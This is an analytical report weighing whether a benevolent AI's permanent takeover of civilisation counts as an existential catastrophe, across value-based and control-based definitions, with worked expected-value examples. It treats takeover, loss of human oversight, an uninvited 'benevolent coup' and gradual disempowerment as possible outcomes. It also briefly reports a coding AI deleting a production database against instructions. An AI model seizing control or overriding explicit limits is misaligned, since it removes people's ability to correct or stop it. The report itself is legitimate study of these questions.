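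Greaves thinks this does no practical harm but would prefer to avoid it. She therefore uses counterfactual imaging, which means imagining that C came about while everything C doesn't cause stayed as it was. Pushing down a barometer's needle doesn't cause a storm, even though a falling needle is good evidence of one. Similarly, finding a secret file doesn't make the regime permanent. When we imagine the resistance finding the file, we keep the chance of permanence at 10 per cent, so in most of the possibilities we imagine, the file is misleading. Expected value stays at 45, so the discovery is not a catastrophe. The dictators' takeover is still a catastrophe because it causes the lock-in.

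The same reasoning applies to good news. People might live for years under an AI whose aims they can't check, then find proof that it is benevolent. The discovery would be a huge relief, but not an existential eucatastrophe, because the AI was just as benevolent before.

### Three rulers

To apply the formula to AI rule, let extinction be worth 0 and the best possible future 100. Suppose that before any AI takes over, humanity has a 40 per cent chance of a future worth 80, a 30 per cent chance of one worth 20 and a 30 per cent chance of extinction. The expected value is 0.4 × 80 + 0.3 × 20 = 38. If alpha is one-half, a takeover is an existential catastrophe if it brings expected value below 19.

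An AI that reliably delivers a future worth 80 raises expected value by 42, from 38 to 80. Greaves counts an event as a eucatastrophe if it brings a gain comparable to or greater than the existing expected value, so this AI's rule would qualify.

Suppose an AI keeps a happy Earth and forgoes everything else, and that this future is worth 5 points. Nobody in that world is suffering, and everyone may prefer it to life today. It is still an existential catastrophe, because 33 of the 38 points are lost, or about 87 per cent. If alpha were 90 per cent, the threshold would be 3.8 points and the happy Earth would narrowly fail to qualify as a catastrophe. Greaves admits that any exact value for alpha is somewhat arbitrary, but she accepts this because the concept itself is vague in the same way.

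The third AI means well but may not be competent. It has a 30 per cent chance of delivering a future worth 70, and otherwise the future is worth nothing. Its rule has an expected value of 21, which is above 19, so the takeover is not an existential catastrophe. This is surprising, because the takeover raises the chance of a worthless future from 30 to 70 per cent. It falls outside the definition only because humanity's prospects were already fairly bleak.

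The table shows how the same three rulers fare from better and worse starting points, with alpha still at one-half. In the hopeful case, humanity has an 80 per cent chance of a future worth 80 and a 20 per cent chance of one worth 30. In the desperate case, it has a 5 per cent chance of a future worth 40 and otherwise goes extinct.

| Ruler | Hopeful start (70) | Original start (38) | Desperate start (2) |
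|---|---|---|---|
| Delivers 80 | Improvement | Eucatastrophe | Eucatastrophe |
| May deliver 70 (worth 21) | Catastrophe | Neither | Eucatastrophe |
| Happy Earth (worth 5) | Catastrophe | Catastrophe | Eucatastrophe |

The same happy Earth is a catastrophe for people who had good prospects and a eucatastrophe for people who were probably about to die. This makes sense if we are deciding whether to accept an AI's rule, because people who would otherwise probably die should accept even a poor alternative. But it also means that if companies or governments recklessly create a high risk of extinction, a takeover that would otherwise have been a catastrophe may stop being one.

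### What people already expected

The starting point also includes whatever chance people already gave to AI rule. Suppose they were 90 per cent sure that a benevolent AI would take over and bring about a future worth 80, and expected a future worth 20 if it didn't. The expected value before the takeover is then 74. The takeover raises that to 80, a gain of only 6, so it hardly counts as a eucatastrophe. Greaves makes the same point about any good event that is already nearly certain.

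Now suppose a treaty permanently bans such an AI and humans keep control. Expected value drops from 74 to 20, a loss of 73 per cent. With alpha at one-half, the treaty is an existential catastrophe because it keeps humans in charge. Someone who holds a value-based definition has to accept this if the numbers are right, though they can reasonably doubt that anyone could ever be 90 per cent sure of a benevolent takeover.

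The answer would be less clear if humanity never built the AI out of mere indecision. Cotton-Barratt and Ord prefer to apply these terms to events, not to things that fail to happen, and decades of indecision may not count as an event in the way that signing a treaty does. Greaves agrees that this usage is natural, so she might call settling another planet a eucatastrophe without calling the failure to settle one a catastrophe.

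The formula is also hard to apply to past events. A century into AI rule, everyone knows that the takeover happened, so assuming that it happened changes nobody's expectations and the formula gives a loss of zero. Greaves suggests judging a past event by the evidence people had before it occurred. This seems right, but historians living under the AI would then have to reconstruct how hopeful their ancestors had reason to be.

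### "An AI takes control" or "a benevolent AI takes control"

The result also depends on how we describe the event. In an example with the original starting point of 38, an AI that takes control has a 10 per cent chance of being benevolent and producing a future worth 80. Otherwise it is indifferent to us and the future is worth nothing. If the event is "an AI takes control", expected value falls to 8 and the takeover is a catastrophe. If the AI is benevolent, the same takeover can also be described as "a benevolent AI takes control", and then expected value rises to 80 and the takeover is a eucatastrophe.

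The AI in the base case is benevolent by stipulation, so the second description applies. People deciding whether to let an AI take control may only be justified in using the first description. So they could be right to treat the takeover as an existential catastrophe, even if their descendants are right to celebrate it.

The right description depends partly on the kind of probability used. Greaves prefers evidential probabilities, which reflect how strongly the available evidence supports each outcome. By that standard, the takeover was a catastrophe for people who had no evidence about the AI's aims. When they later learn that it is benevolent, their expectations rise from 8 to 80, but the discovery is only good news, for the reason given above. Humanity would then have suffered an existential catastrophe and ended up with an excellent future without a eucatastrophe in between.

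Cotton-Barratt and Ord mean objective probabilities, which don't depend on what anyone knows. If the AI's good aims were already fixed when it took power, the objective chance of a good future was high from that day, and the takeover was a eucatastrophe all along. This is tidier, but Greaves points out that objective chances depend on how finely we describe the world. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even, which makes sense if we describe the world in terms of governments and armies, but perhaps not if we describe it atom by atom. Similarly, a description that includes the AI's inner workings might make benevolence nearly certain, while one that covers only the politics of the takeover might leave it at 10 per cent. Greaves mildly prefers evidential probabilities because they avoid this complication.

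### A model in which takeover is the best outcome

Some economists value AI takeover purely by its results. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, model what happens once AI can do every economically valuable task better than people. Much like the base case, they define a takeover as an irreversible change after which the AI makes the most important decisions and humans can no longer interfere. In their best scenario, "cornucopia", the AI's goals match human flourishing and continue to do so as it learns and improves itself.

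In the model, a safe AI takeover is always better than keeping humans in charge. If humans keep making the big decisions, the economy grows at 1.75 per cent a year, because they are slow and delay everything else. After a takeover it might grow at 20 to 30 per cent. Welfare depends only on how much people consume and whether they survive, so a safe takeover speeds up growth and has no downside. The model leaves out the loss of self-government, so its result can't be used to judge whether that loss matters. Growiec and Prettner mention loss of agency and purpose only as a side effect that could build up under a badly designed AI and add to the risk of extinction or permanent incapacity.

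Their wording is less consistent than their model. They describe "p(doom)", the popular shorthand for the probability of an AI disaster, as the probability of "human extinction or permanent disempowerment". But they calculate it by counting only takeovers in which the AI's goals are bad from the start, or later go astray and the AI can't correct them. For illustration, suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that such AI arrives, a 50 per cent chance that it then takes over, a 50 per cent chance that its goals are bad, and, if they are good, a 50 per cent chance that they go astray. By their formula, p(doom) is 18.75 per cent. There is a further 6.25 per cent chance of a benevolent takeover, in which people are also permanently disempowered in the ordinary sense of having no power to interfere. Taken literally, their definition would therefore give 25 per cent.

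The value of a benevolent takeover in the model depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption stops making people better off. Growiec and Prettner compare the assumption that each doubling of consumption always adds the same amount of wellbeing with one they consider more realistic, that wellbeing approaches a ceiling. With 30 per cent growth and a 3 per cent annual discount on future wellbeing, a planner who assumes no ceiling would accept up to a 45 per cent chance of immediate extinction for a chance at cornucopia, compared with only about one in 100,000 for a planner who assumes a ceiling.

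If there is no ceiling on the wellbeing that consumption can provide, these figures imply that a safe and benevolent takeover raises total welfare by about 83 per cent, which is arguably a eucatastrophe. If there is a ceiling, the takeover raises welfare by about a thousandth of one per cent, because people would have nearly reached the ceiling anyway.

The figures also show that a value-based definition can fail to count a takeover as an existential catastrophe even when nobody should agree to it. With the ceiling, the planner should reject a takeover that carries a 10 per cent risk of immediate extinction, because it offers almost nothing in return. But that takeover destroys only about a tenth of expected welfare. With alpha at one-half, it would count as an existential catastrophe only if the risk reached about 50 per cent, or about 73 per cent without the ceiling.

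### Pleasant futures that may be worth little

An AI also needs a way to combine different people's wellbeing, and Growiec and Prettner show that reasonable-looking methods could produce very different worlds. An AI that maximised total wellbeing might create a vast population whose lives were barely worth living. One that maximised average wellbeing might keep the population small, by birth control or even by killing people. One that maximised only the wellbeing of the worst-off person would redistribute until everyone had the same. Many people would hate to live under at least one of these AIs, even though all three aim at human welfare.

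Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, argue that even a future almost everyone would enjoy may miss most of the value it could have had. Their main example is "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people live very happy lives on Earth or beyond. They are free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others, war has ended, nature has recovered, and animals suffer very little. With an AI in charge, this would be a good example of the base case.

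To put a number on such a future, they compare it with gambles. Extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future is worth 1, where "best feasible" means what humanity would achieve if things went exceptionally well. A future is worth 0.5 if it is as good as a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction. In an illustrative table, they value common-sense utopia at 0.8 on theories that put an upper limit on how good the future can be, and at 0.0001 on a theory without a limit. Someone who held the latter theory should prefer a 1 in 5,000 chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise, to a guarantee of common-sense utopia.

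The low figure comes mostly from scale. Humanity could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so if value grows in proportion to the resources put to good use, a civilisation that makes ideal use of only the Milky Way achieves one 20-billionth of what is possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill also think that the best uses of resources are probably far better than nearly all the others, so a civilisation of free and happy people could fill the universe and still fall far short of what is possible.

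They also suspect that value is more like a product of several factors than a sum. A person with good health, friends and plenty of money can still be miserable if they have severe depression, and the value of a whole future might depend in the same way on happiness, freedom, diversity and the treatment of digital minds. In a simple version with five such factors, each equally likely to score anything from 0 to 1, the average future is worth about 0.03. Even a future better than three-quarters of the others is worth only 0.034. If a future under AI rule scored 0.9 on four factors and 0.05 on the fifth, it would also be worth about 0.03. Most humans might never notice the problem if the weak factor were the treatment of digital minds.

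Moorhouse and MacAskill think that putting an upper limit on value usually doesn't solve the problem. If the limit applies to the whole universe, which may contain a vast number of other civilisations, humanity's share is so small that value still rises in proportion to what we do. If the limit applies only to humanity's contribution, common-sense utopia can get close to it. But they think it most natural to count good and bad things separately, and then a small amount of evil can cancel an enormous amount of good. If a future as small as common-sense utopia already gets halfway to the limit on goodness, and badness works the same way, one star system's worth of suffering in an otherwise flourishing universe would cancel at least half of the achievable value.

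This could reverse the ranking of the two AI rulers from the start of the report. If value has no limit, the AI that fills the galaxies does very well and the one that stays at home achieves almost nothing. If value has a low limit and good and bad count separately, the AI that stays at home does well, while the other must keep billions of galaxies almost completely free of suffering to do well. Moorhouse and MacAskill identify one type of theory on which great futures are fairly easy to reach, which sets a low limit on value and subtracts the bad from the good before applying that limit. They consider it implausible, partly because it may imply that extinction is better than a small chance of something terrible.

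Their argument mainly concerns a society that isn't trying to produce the best possible outcome, and they allow that one that was trying might succeed. An AI with final power over civilisation could certainly try. But the AI in the base case aims at what people value and, as they point out, most people today don't feel that the world would be better just for having more people in it. An AI that faithfully served present-day wishes would probably build something like common-sense utopia and go no further. On a theory without a limit, giving people what they wanted might therefore make its rule an existential catastrophe.

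Even then, the formula compares AI rule with what people would otherwise have done. Humans who kept control might also have settled for common-sense utopia, in which case AI rule has not made their future less valuable. AI rule is a catastrophe only if humans had a reasonable chance of doing far better.

The strongest objection to the low figure is that hardly anyone would take the gambles it would justify. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) concedes that no future seems good enough to justify a 99.9 per cent risk of extinction when common-sense utopia is available for certain. That is a good reason to doubt theories on which common-sense utopia is nearly worthless, though theories with an upper limit on value have serious problems of their own. Giving equal weight to the three theories in Moorhouse and MacAskill's table puts the value of common-sense utopia at about 0.53. They warn that this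 average assumes that every theory attaches the same importance to the gap between extinction and the best future. The methods of combining theories that they find more plausible give more influence to the theory without a limit.

A future with a low score also need not be bleak. A contributor to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against assuming that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible one must be barren or hollow. Our own world, without its harm and pain, might score no higher than that.

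### Futures in between

*Beyond Existential Risk* challenges the habit of sorting futures into catastrophes and successes. Sorting them this way would be harmless if nearly every possible future were close to worthless or close to the best, but a permanent ruler could make the future almost anything from the worst possible to the best, depending on what it wanted. *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, says this applies to an immortal AI as well as a human dictator.

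To keep track of the futures in between, *Beyond Existential Risk* splits an action's effect into the value gained by changing the chance of catastrophe and the value gained by changing how good the future is if no catastrophe happens. Suppose, for simplicity, that only extinction counts as a catastrophe. At the original starting point, humanity has a 70 per cent chance of surviving, and the future is worth about 54 on average if it does. If an AI guarantees survival but delivers a future worth only 40, removing the risk adds about 16 points and lowering the quality of the future subtracts about 14, for a net gain of about 2. Bostrom's maxipok rule would strongly favour this AI because it raises the chance of an OK outcome from 70 to 100 per cent. The rule would favour the AI just as strongly if it delivered a future worth 30, which would leave humanity about 8 points worse off than at the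 starting point.

One commenter on *Against Maxipok* thinks that futures in between are less common than this suggests. On this view, most ways of locking civilisation in to something short of the best would leave it with less than a tenth of the value it could otherwise have had, and so would be existential catastrophes. Permanent rule by an AI with slightly mistaken values would then usually be a catastrophe, however kind the AI was. This is plausible if value has no limit and the best uses of resources are vastly better than the rest. But if common-sense utopia is worth 0.8, a kind ruler could make much larger mistakes without causing a catastrophe.

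## What do definitions by lost control say?

Under benevolent AI rule, people lose their say over civilisation but keep control of their daily lives. Whether they have "lost control" therefore depends on which kind of power is meant. Bales distinguishes three forms of disempowerment: domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement.

Domination is illegitimate power over someone else. One party has power over another if it can get them to do things they wouldn't otherwise do, and this can be acceptable. Bales borrows an example from the philosopher Amy Allen. An honourable basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays where. The players consent to this, and the coach does it to improve their skills, careers and wellbeing, so the coach doesn't disempower them. Bales mostly leaves open what makes power illegitimate, though he thinks it plausibly matters whether the powerful party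 could act against people's interests or ignore them.

Like the coach, the AI in the base case uses its power for people's benefit. But players can leave a team and clubs can sack a coach, whereas nobody can leave the AI's civilisation or remove the AI. On one view that Allen discusses, power over someone is domination unless the powerful party uses it for that person's benefit, so the AI dominates nobody. Philosophers in the republican tradition instead ask whether the AI could turn on people without having to answer for it. By that test it dominates everyone, even if it never would turn on them. Bales mentions that AI systems might set up institutions to limit what any one of them could do to humans. A benevolent AI might do this too, but then other machines, not people, would hold it in check.

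Incapacitation is the loss of the power to build a good everyday life, with food, shelter, friends and worthwhile things to do. It doesn't happen in the base case. One party can gain this kind of power without others losing any. Bales gives the example of a researcher who gets rich by curing cancer, which also leaves other people healthier and able to do more. An AI ruler that cured cancer could likewise leave people more capable than they are today.

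Disenfranchisement, humanity's loss of influence over how civilisation develops, clearly happens in the base case, but it could also happen if humans had much more self-government. Bales imagines humans keeping most of Earth's resources and running a flourishing society here, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation across it. Humans would still govern Earth but have no say in how most of civilisation develops.

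Bales isn't sure whether to call this disempowerment. He finds it hard to separate what the word means from whether the arrangement is bad, because the worse the arrangement is, the more reasonable the word becomes. So anyone who defines existential catastrophe in terms of disempowerment to avoid arguments about value may have to settle those arguments before they can say whether anyone is disempowered. Bales also suggests that human disenfranchisement might be just if AI systems had moral status and greatly outnumbered us, though this wouldn't mean that we should create them. His conclusion that AI systems would probably dominate us is about indifferent AI, not benevolent AI.

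### Losing control of a machine

Official definitions of "loss of control" are mostly about AI systems rather than the course of civilisation. The Code of Practice accompanying the European Union's AI Act, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes AI systems that operate "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control".

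The base case meets both definitions, since nobody can direct the AI, switch it off or regain control. But neither definition implies that this is an existential catastrophe. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, point out how minor a loss of control could be. Read literally, the Code's wording covers a real incident in which an AI coding tool wiped a production database despite explicit instructions not to change anything. The Safety Report's wording doesn't, because people easily regained control. Stix and colleagues doubt that the Code is meant to apply so broadly, since it treats loss of control as a "systemic risk", which must significantly affect the European market.

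The Safety Report's definition refers to "anyone's" control, so it doesn't apply if a dictator commands an AI that runs the world, even though nearly everyone has lost power. It would apply if the dictator died without an heir and the AI carried on by itself, even if the AI were much kinder than the dictator.

Some definitions of loss of control also mention harm. Stix and colleagues quote one from the research organisation RAND, which describes human oversight failing to constrain an AI, "leading to unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences". This definition depends partly on how things turn out, so it would not cover benevolent AI rule that people set up deliberately and that went as they hoped.

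People can lose control to an AI that never disobeys them. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) repeats the 2025 Safety Report's distinction between active and passive loss of control. In active loss, AI systems get around or oppose human oversight. In passive loss, people hand over important decisions because they trust the AI or because their competitors are doing the same. A benevolent AI could come to power either way. The paper itself defines loss of control as developers no longer being able to reliably predict or steer a system. People might predict a benevolent ruler quite well, at least in that they could count on it to look after them, but they couldn't steer it.

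*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) proposes that control means setting goals and achieving them. By this standard, it is less obvious that people lose control in the base case. The paper's example is a farmer who has a great harvest but goes hungry because he can't cook. Influence over the world is not much use to people who still can't get what they need. An AI that brought peace and cured diseases might therefore give people more control than they have ever had, because they have wanted both for centuries without achieving them. But they would lose the ability to set new goals for civilisation and make the AI follow them. Someone who cares mostly about achieving goals will judge the base case much as someone using a value-based definition would, while someone who insists that people must also set the goals will see a serious loss.

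*Reframing AI Loss of Control* also treats control as a matter of degree, and notes that people can lose some of it to AI far below superintelligence. A control-based definition of existential catastrophe therefore needs a threshold, just as Greaves's definition needs a value for alpha. Otherwise, a small but permanent loss of influence would count.

### Measuring lost control by the damage

Stix and colleagues sort losses of control by severity (how many people they affect, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). They reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of them detailed enough to estimate the economic cost. They call a loss of control that costs less than about $1.4 billion a "deviation", based on a threshold the US government has used for events of national importance. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage that people can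 eventually contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible. Eight of the 12 scenarios are bounded, and the other four are strict and end in human extinction.

They draw the line between bounded and strict loss of control at existential catastrophe in Ord's sense. They also describe that line as the point where humanity "loses control over its future in an absolute sense". By that description, benevolent AI rule is a strict loss of control. But they say strict loss of control causes maximum damage or suffering, and the base case causes none. They don't have to resolve this conflict, because they exclude both human disempowerment and positive outcomes from their study.

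Their chart couldn't show the base case anyway. It has separate axes for severity and persistence, but persistence is hard to price, so they use the same cost estimate for both. This is reasonable for disasters, which usually cost more the longer they last. But a harmless, permanent loss of control would need the lowest possible score for severity and the highest possible score for persistence, and a single cost estimate can't give both.

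### When institutions no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how humanity could lose its influence without any AI trying to take it. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people to keep them running. About 60 per cent of US economic output has gone to pay for labour for over a century, and governments everywhere have needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers.

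If AI can do all this work more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to look after people. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states funded by oil revenue, whose governments can be less attentive to citizens because they don't rely on taxing them. It may also be hard to use one institution to correct another. A government could tax AI companies and support everyone who had lost their job, but those people would then depend on the government and have less leverage over it than taxpayers do now.

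Kulveit and colleagues conclude that this could lead to an effectively irreversible loss of human influence, and to an existential catastrophe through humanity's permanent disempowerment. Their main argument is about consequences, although their conclusion sounds like a control-based definition. People with no influence over the economy might be outbid by AI systems for land and energy, and eventually be unable to feed themselves. They add that human flourishing needs substantial resources, so permanent disempowerment could plausibly end in extinction or something similar. A value-based definition would also count that as a catastrophe.

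Kulveit and colleagues also discuss a milder outcome, "relative disempowerment", which is closer to the base case. People stay rich or get richer, but their share of influence shrinks. Human culture might flourish but become marginal next to culture made by machines. They compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, some of which are in certain ways more vibrant than ever, though marginal within modern states. They call this "not obviously bad in and of itself", but worry that people would be less able to resist harmful ideologies and addictive entertainment. They also accept that government by AI might look efficient and even benevolent, with less crime and better public services, but worry that a state that didn't need its citizens would gradually stop serving them. In both cases, they value human influence mainly as a safeguard against such harms.

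Kulveit and colleagues come closer to valuing control for its own sake when they discuss the economy. They say it would be an enormous loss of human potential if people could no longer direct resources towards ends they had chosen, even if living standards never fell below today's. However, in the economy they describe, almost all activity might eventually go towards running AI systems and pursuing goals unrelated to humans, so people would lose the benefit of those resources as well as their power over them. In the base case, people lose only the power, because the AI uses the resources for things people value. Kulveit and colleagues don't discuss whether that alone would be a catastrophe.

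Their argument also starts from "misaligned" institutions, meaning ones that increasingly fail to give people what they want. The AI in the base case does give people what they want. They could reasonably object that this wouldn't last, since nothing would force the AI to keep doing it. That is a reason to doubt that the base case could happen, but it doesn't show that the base case would be a catastrophe if it did.

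### Prosperous but powerless

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines permanent disempowerment as humanity's permanent loss of meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course, with no realistic way of getting it back. Under this definition, which fits the base case almost exactly, people can be disempowered even if they survive and prosper. They have meaningful influence if they can use their institutions to change important goals, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI, even if they don't supervise every decision. If an AI ran everything for a century but people could vote it out at any time, they would not be disempowered in this sense.

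The paper gives two different answers on whether permanent disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. The first is a formula:

E = E<sub>bio</sub> ∪ E<sub>civ</sub> ∪ E<sub>agency</sub>

An existential outcome, E, happens if humanity goes extinct (E<sub>bio</sub>), permanently loses the capacity to sustain a viable civilisation (E<sub>civ</sub>) or permanently loses meaningful influence (E<sub>agency</sub>). The symbol ∪ means that any one of these is enough. Benevolent AI rule causes the third, so by this formula it is an existential catastrophe, however well people live.

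But Sienicki and Sienicki also write that a loss of influence is existential only if it is extensive and permanent enough to limit humanity's future potential. They accept that judging this involves deciding which forms of influence matter and whose interests count. By this second standard, the base case might not be a catastrophe, because a good ruler could preserve most of humanity's potential, at least if potential is measured by expected value.

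The two standards can produce very different risk estimates. Suppose that giving AI systems more authority has a 10 per cent chance of ending in extinction, a 50 per cent chance of permanent AI rule that preserves humanity's potential, and a 40 per cent chance of humans staying in charge. By the formula, the risk of an existential outcome is 60 per cent. If disempowerment counts only when it curtails humanity's potential, the risk is 10 per cent.

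Sienicki and Sienicki separate how much influence people have now from how likely they are to lose it for good. People who had handed nearly everything to an AI for a fixed term of 20 years might have almost no influence today but a very good chance of getting it back. People might also control everything today but be very likely to lose all of that control within a few decades. Permanent disempowerment has not yet happened in either case.

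### Disempowerment that nobody intended

The last step of Carlsmith's argument is that the permanent and *unintentional* disempowerment of nearly all humans would be an existential catastrophe. He includes "unintentional" because he thinks sharing power with AI systems may be the right thing to do, especially if they are conscious and cooperative. Such systems might have legitimate claims of their own. But he wants people to choose this knowing what they are doing and why.

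Only human intentions matter here. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* likewise uses "unintentional" to mean that no human intends the loss of control, though the AI may. If an AI carefully planned a benevolent coup that no human intended, the resulting disempowerment of humanity would therefore count as unintentional.

Carlsmith's qualifier means that his claim applies to benevolent AI rule if the AI took power uninvited, but not if people knowingly chose to be ruled by it for ever. That choice could still be a bad one, since the AI might go on to waste most of the future. Even when the claim applies, it isn't true by definition, because Carlsmith understands an existential catastrophe as a drastic loss of value. He accepts that anyone who is optimistic about what the AI would do with the future should expect disempowerment to cause a much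 smaller loss.

One possible reason for such optimism, Carlsmith says, is that all sufficiently intelligent systems might come to share the same goals because those goals are objectively right. He finds this unconvincing. If someone programs an AI to try to lose at chess, he argues, making it more intelligent won't lead it to see that it ought to win, or that it ought to reduce poverty instead. Another reason is that the AI systems that disempowered us might happen to be happy or to share some of our values. In the base case, the optimist is right by stipulation, so Carlsmith's claim seems false of an uninvited but benevolent ruler, unless having a ruler forced on us is itself an enormous loss of value.

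Someone with a control-based definition could instead say that an existential catastrophe is any permanent loss of control that people didn't choose. Suppose the same AI comes to rule two worlds, one by winning a referendum and the other by simply taking over. Even if the worlds have the same laws and equally happy people, and are indistinguishable a thousand years later, only the second has suffered an existential catastrophe. This is strange if the term is meant to describe how badly the future has gone. It makes more sense if the term describes a wrong done to humanity, because we also distinguish a gift from a theft when the same person ends up with the same thing.

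The qualifier is also hard to apply to the gradual process that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Each company and government chooses to rely on AI a little more, usually for good reasons, but nobody chooses to give up power for ever. This would not meet Carlsmith's condition that people know what they are doing, so their disempowerment would probably count as unintentional. But hardly any large historical change would meet that condition. Even a referendum on AI rule might not, if voters couldn't check what the AI would do once in power.

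### Four choices

A definition of existential catastrophe by lost control has to specify who must lose control, over what, how permanently, and whether it matters if they gave it up by choice. The table compares the main definitions on these points. The first two rows define loss of control without classifying it as a catastrophe.

| Definition | Who loses control | Over what | How permanently | Only if unchosen? |
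|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Humans | An AI model | Not specified | No |
| Safety Report, 2025 | Everyone | AI systems | No clear way back | No |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Humanity | Economy, culture and states | Effectively irreversible | No |
| Sienicki and Sienicki | Humanity | Civilisation's long-term course | No realistic way back | No |
| Carlsmith | Nearly all humans | Power in general | Permanent | Yes |

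The first choice matters if a few people keep some power. Suppose a council of ten people could overrule the AI. Humanity would not be fully disenfranchised in Bales's sense, because some humans would still influence civilisation's course. But the other eight billion would be no more able to change that course than in the base case. A definition that requires every human to lose control would not count this as a catastrophe, but one that requires only that nearly everyone does might. Who gains the power matters less. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees are disempowered relative to humans even though no single human or institution rules the world, and many competing AI systems could leave humans equally powerless.

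If what matters is control over one's own life, benevolent AI rule is not a catastrophe, because people have at least as much of it as before. If what matters is control over civilisation, the base case is a catastrophe, and so is the future in which humans govern only Earth. A definition might also have to cover control over one's own opinions. Bales notes that AI systems could influence civilisation indirectly by shaping what people want and believe. He doesn't call this disenfranchisement, because people would still make the decisions, but he thinks it raises similar problems.

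Control-based definitions have the same difficulty with permanence as Bostrom's. If people living under an AI regained power against the odds, their loss of control wouldn't have been permanent, so strictly speaking there would have been no catastrophe. A definition could avoid this by counting any event that makes permanent loss of control very likely. But then a catastrophe could happen while humans were still in charge, for example on the day they signed a treaty that made AI rule almost inevitable.

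The last choice is whether to exempt voluntary losses of control. Without an exemption, any permanent handover of power by humanity would count as an existential catastrophe, even if everyone voted for it after centuries of debate. A definition that includes the exemption has to specify whose consent is needed, and people born after the vote can't consent in advance.

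## Is losing self-government itself a loss of value?

A value-based definition can also count benevolent AI rule as an existential catastrophe if governing ourselves is part of what makes a future good. An AI could then provide peace, health and plenty, and the future would still lack something very valuable. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues for something close to this. He starts from a 1970 remark by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, that once computers got control we might never get it back, and that if we were lucky they might keep us as pets. Many people who worry about AI have therefore tried to work out how to make such machines care about us. Sparrow thinks this misses the point, because we would still be in the position of pets even if the machines treated us kindly.

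### Why a kind AI would still be a master

Sparrow relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican account of freedom. According to Pettit, one party dominates another to the extent that it can arbitrarily interfere in choices the other is in a position to make, and people are free only if nobody dominates them. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces the more powerful party to respect the interests of the people affected, as those people see them. A democratic government can therefore tax its citizens without dominating them, because they can challenge the tax and vote the government out. A slave owner who never gives an order still dominates his slaves, because he could give one at any time.

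*Digital Domination* (2025) contrasts this with two more familiar ideas of freedom. Negative freedom is the absence of interference, and positive freedom is the ability to act in certain ways, especially by bringing one's impulses under rational control. People in the base case have a lot of negative freedom, and a wise ruler might help them gain more positive freedom. But on Pettit's account they are hardly free, if at all.

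According to this argument, we are free only if no one can interfere in our choices at will. A superintelligent AI could interfere in this way, because it could outwit any attempt to limit its power. Kindness would affect how the AI used this power, but the AI would still have it. Even a friendly AI would therefore dominate us, and we would be unfree.

One suggestion Sparrow considers is that the AI would interfere only when this served our interests. He replies that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator unless people can resist. Another is that the AI would ask us what we wanted and then carry it out, much as a civil service does for a parliament. Sparrow sees some merit in this, but citizens who aren't convinced by their government can stop it and, as a last resort, overthrow it, whereas nobody could overthrow a superintelligent AI.

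The hardest case for Sparrow is an AI guaranteed never to want to harm us. He admits that this case strains republican intuitions, but he thinks we would still be unfree because the AI could harm us if it wanted to. We would be free only if it *could not* act against our interests, presumably because its design prevented it from ever wanting to. Sparrow doubts that anyone could build such an AI. Fixing its aims forever would also be dangerous if it had slightly misunderstood our interests. But the difference between an AI that will never want to harm us and one that can't want to is very small, and it is hard to believe that most of the future's value depends on it.

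Sparrow also uses Pettit's "eyeball test", which people pass if they can look each other in the eye as equals, without fear or flattery. People who depended on an AI's goodwill would have a strong incentive to please it, and might find it hard to make plans while worrying about how it would react. These harms aren't inevitable. People who had good reason to trust the AI might hardly think about it, though Sparrow would still consider them unfree.

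He calls the arrival of superintelligent AI "disastrous" for humanity, however friendly the AI, and thinks this gives us a strong reason to stop research that might lead to it. But he accepts that there might be circumstances in which we should agree to become an AI's pet. So he seems to think that gaining some benefits, or avoiding some dangers, could justify the loss of freedom.

### The comparison with God

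Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, breaks Sparrow's argument into three premises:

1. We should want to be free.
2. If we should want freedom, we should also want to live without a master.
3. If we should want to live without a master, we should hope that no friendly superintelligent AI ever exists.

Luck then replaces the AI with God, understood as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good. God could interfere in any human choice, and nobody could overthrow God or meet God as an equal. God's goodness doesn't remove this power any more than an AI's kindness does. Sparrow suggests that a machine incapable of wanting to harm us might not be a genuine agent, but most philosophers don't think that being unable to want anything immoral stops God from being one. Luck concludes that anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should also hope that God doesn't exist.

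Some people would happily accept this conclusion, but those who would like God to exist have to reject a premise. Luck suggests rejecting the first. He argues that we should want to be "optimally" free rather than completely free in Pettit's sense. To be optimally free is to be as free as we can be while leaving room for a power that interferes only when interfering is right. He doesn't deny that a friendly AI would dominate us.

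To support this, Luck imagines a humanity that has grown decadent and fearful and decides to attack any alien civilisation that might one day threaten its luxury. If its friendly AI can't act against human interests, humanity destroys or enslaves the aliens, whereas an AI that can would stop the attack. The second AI dominates humanity, but he thinks it is clearly better. He also cites Anca Gheaus's argument that parents should have some dominating power over their children, because children would otherwise lose care and intimacy that matter more to them than freedom from domination.

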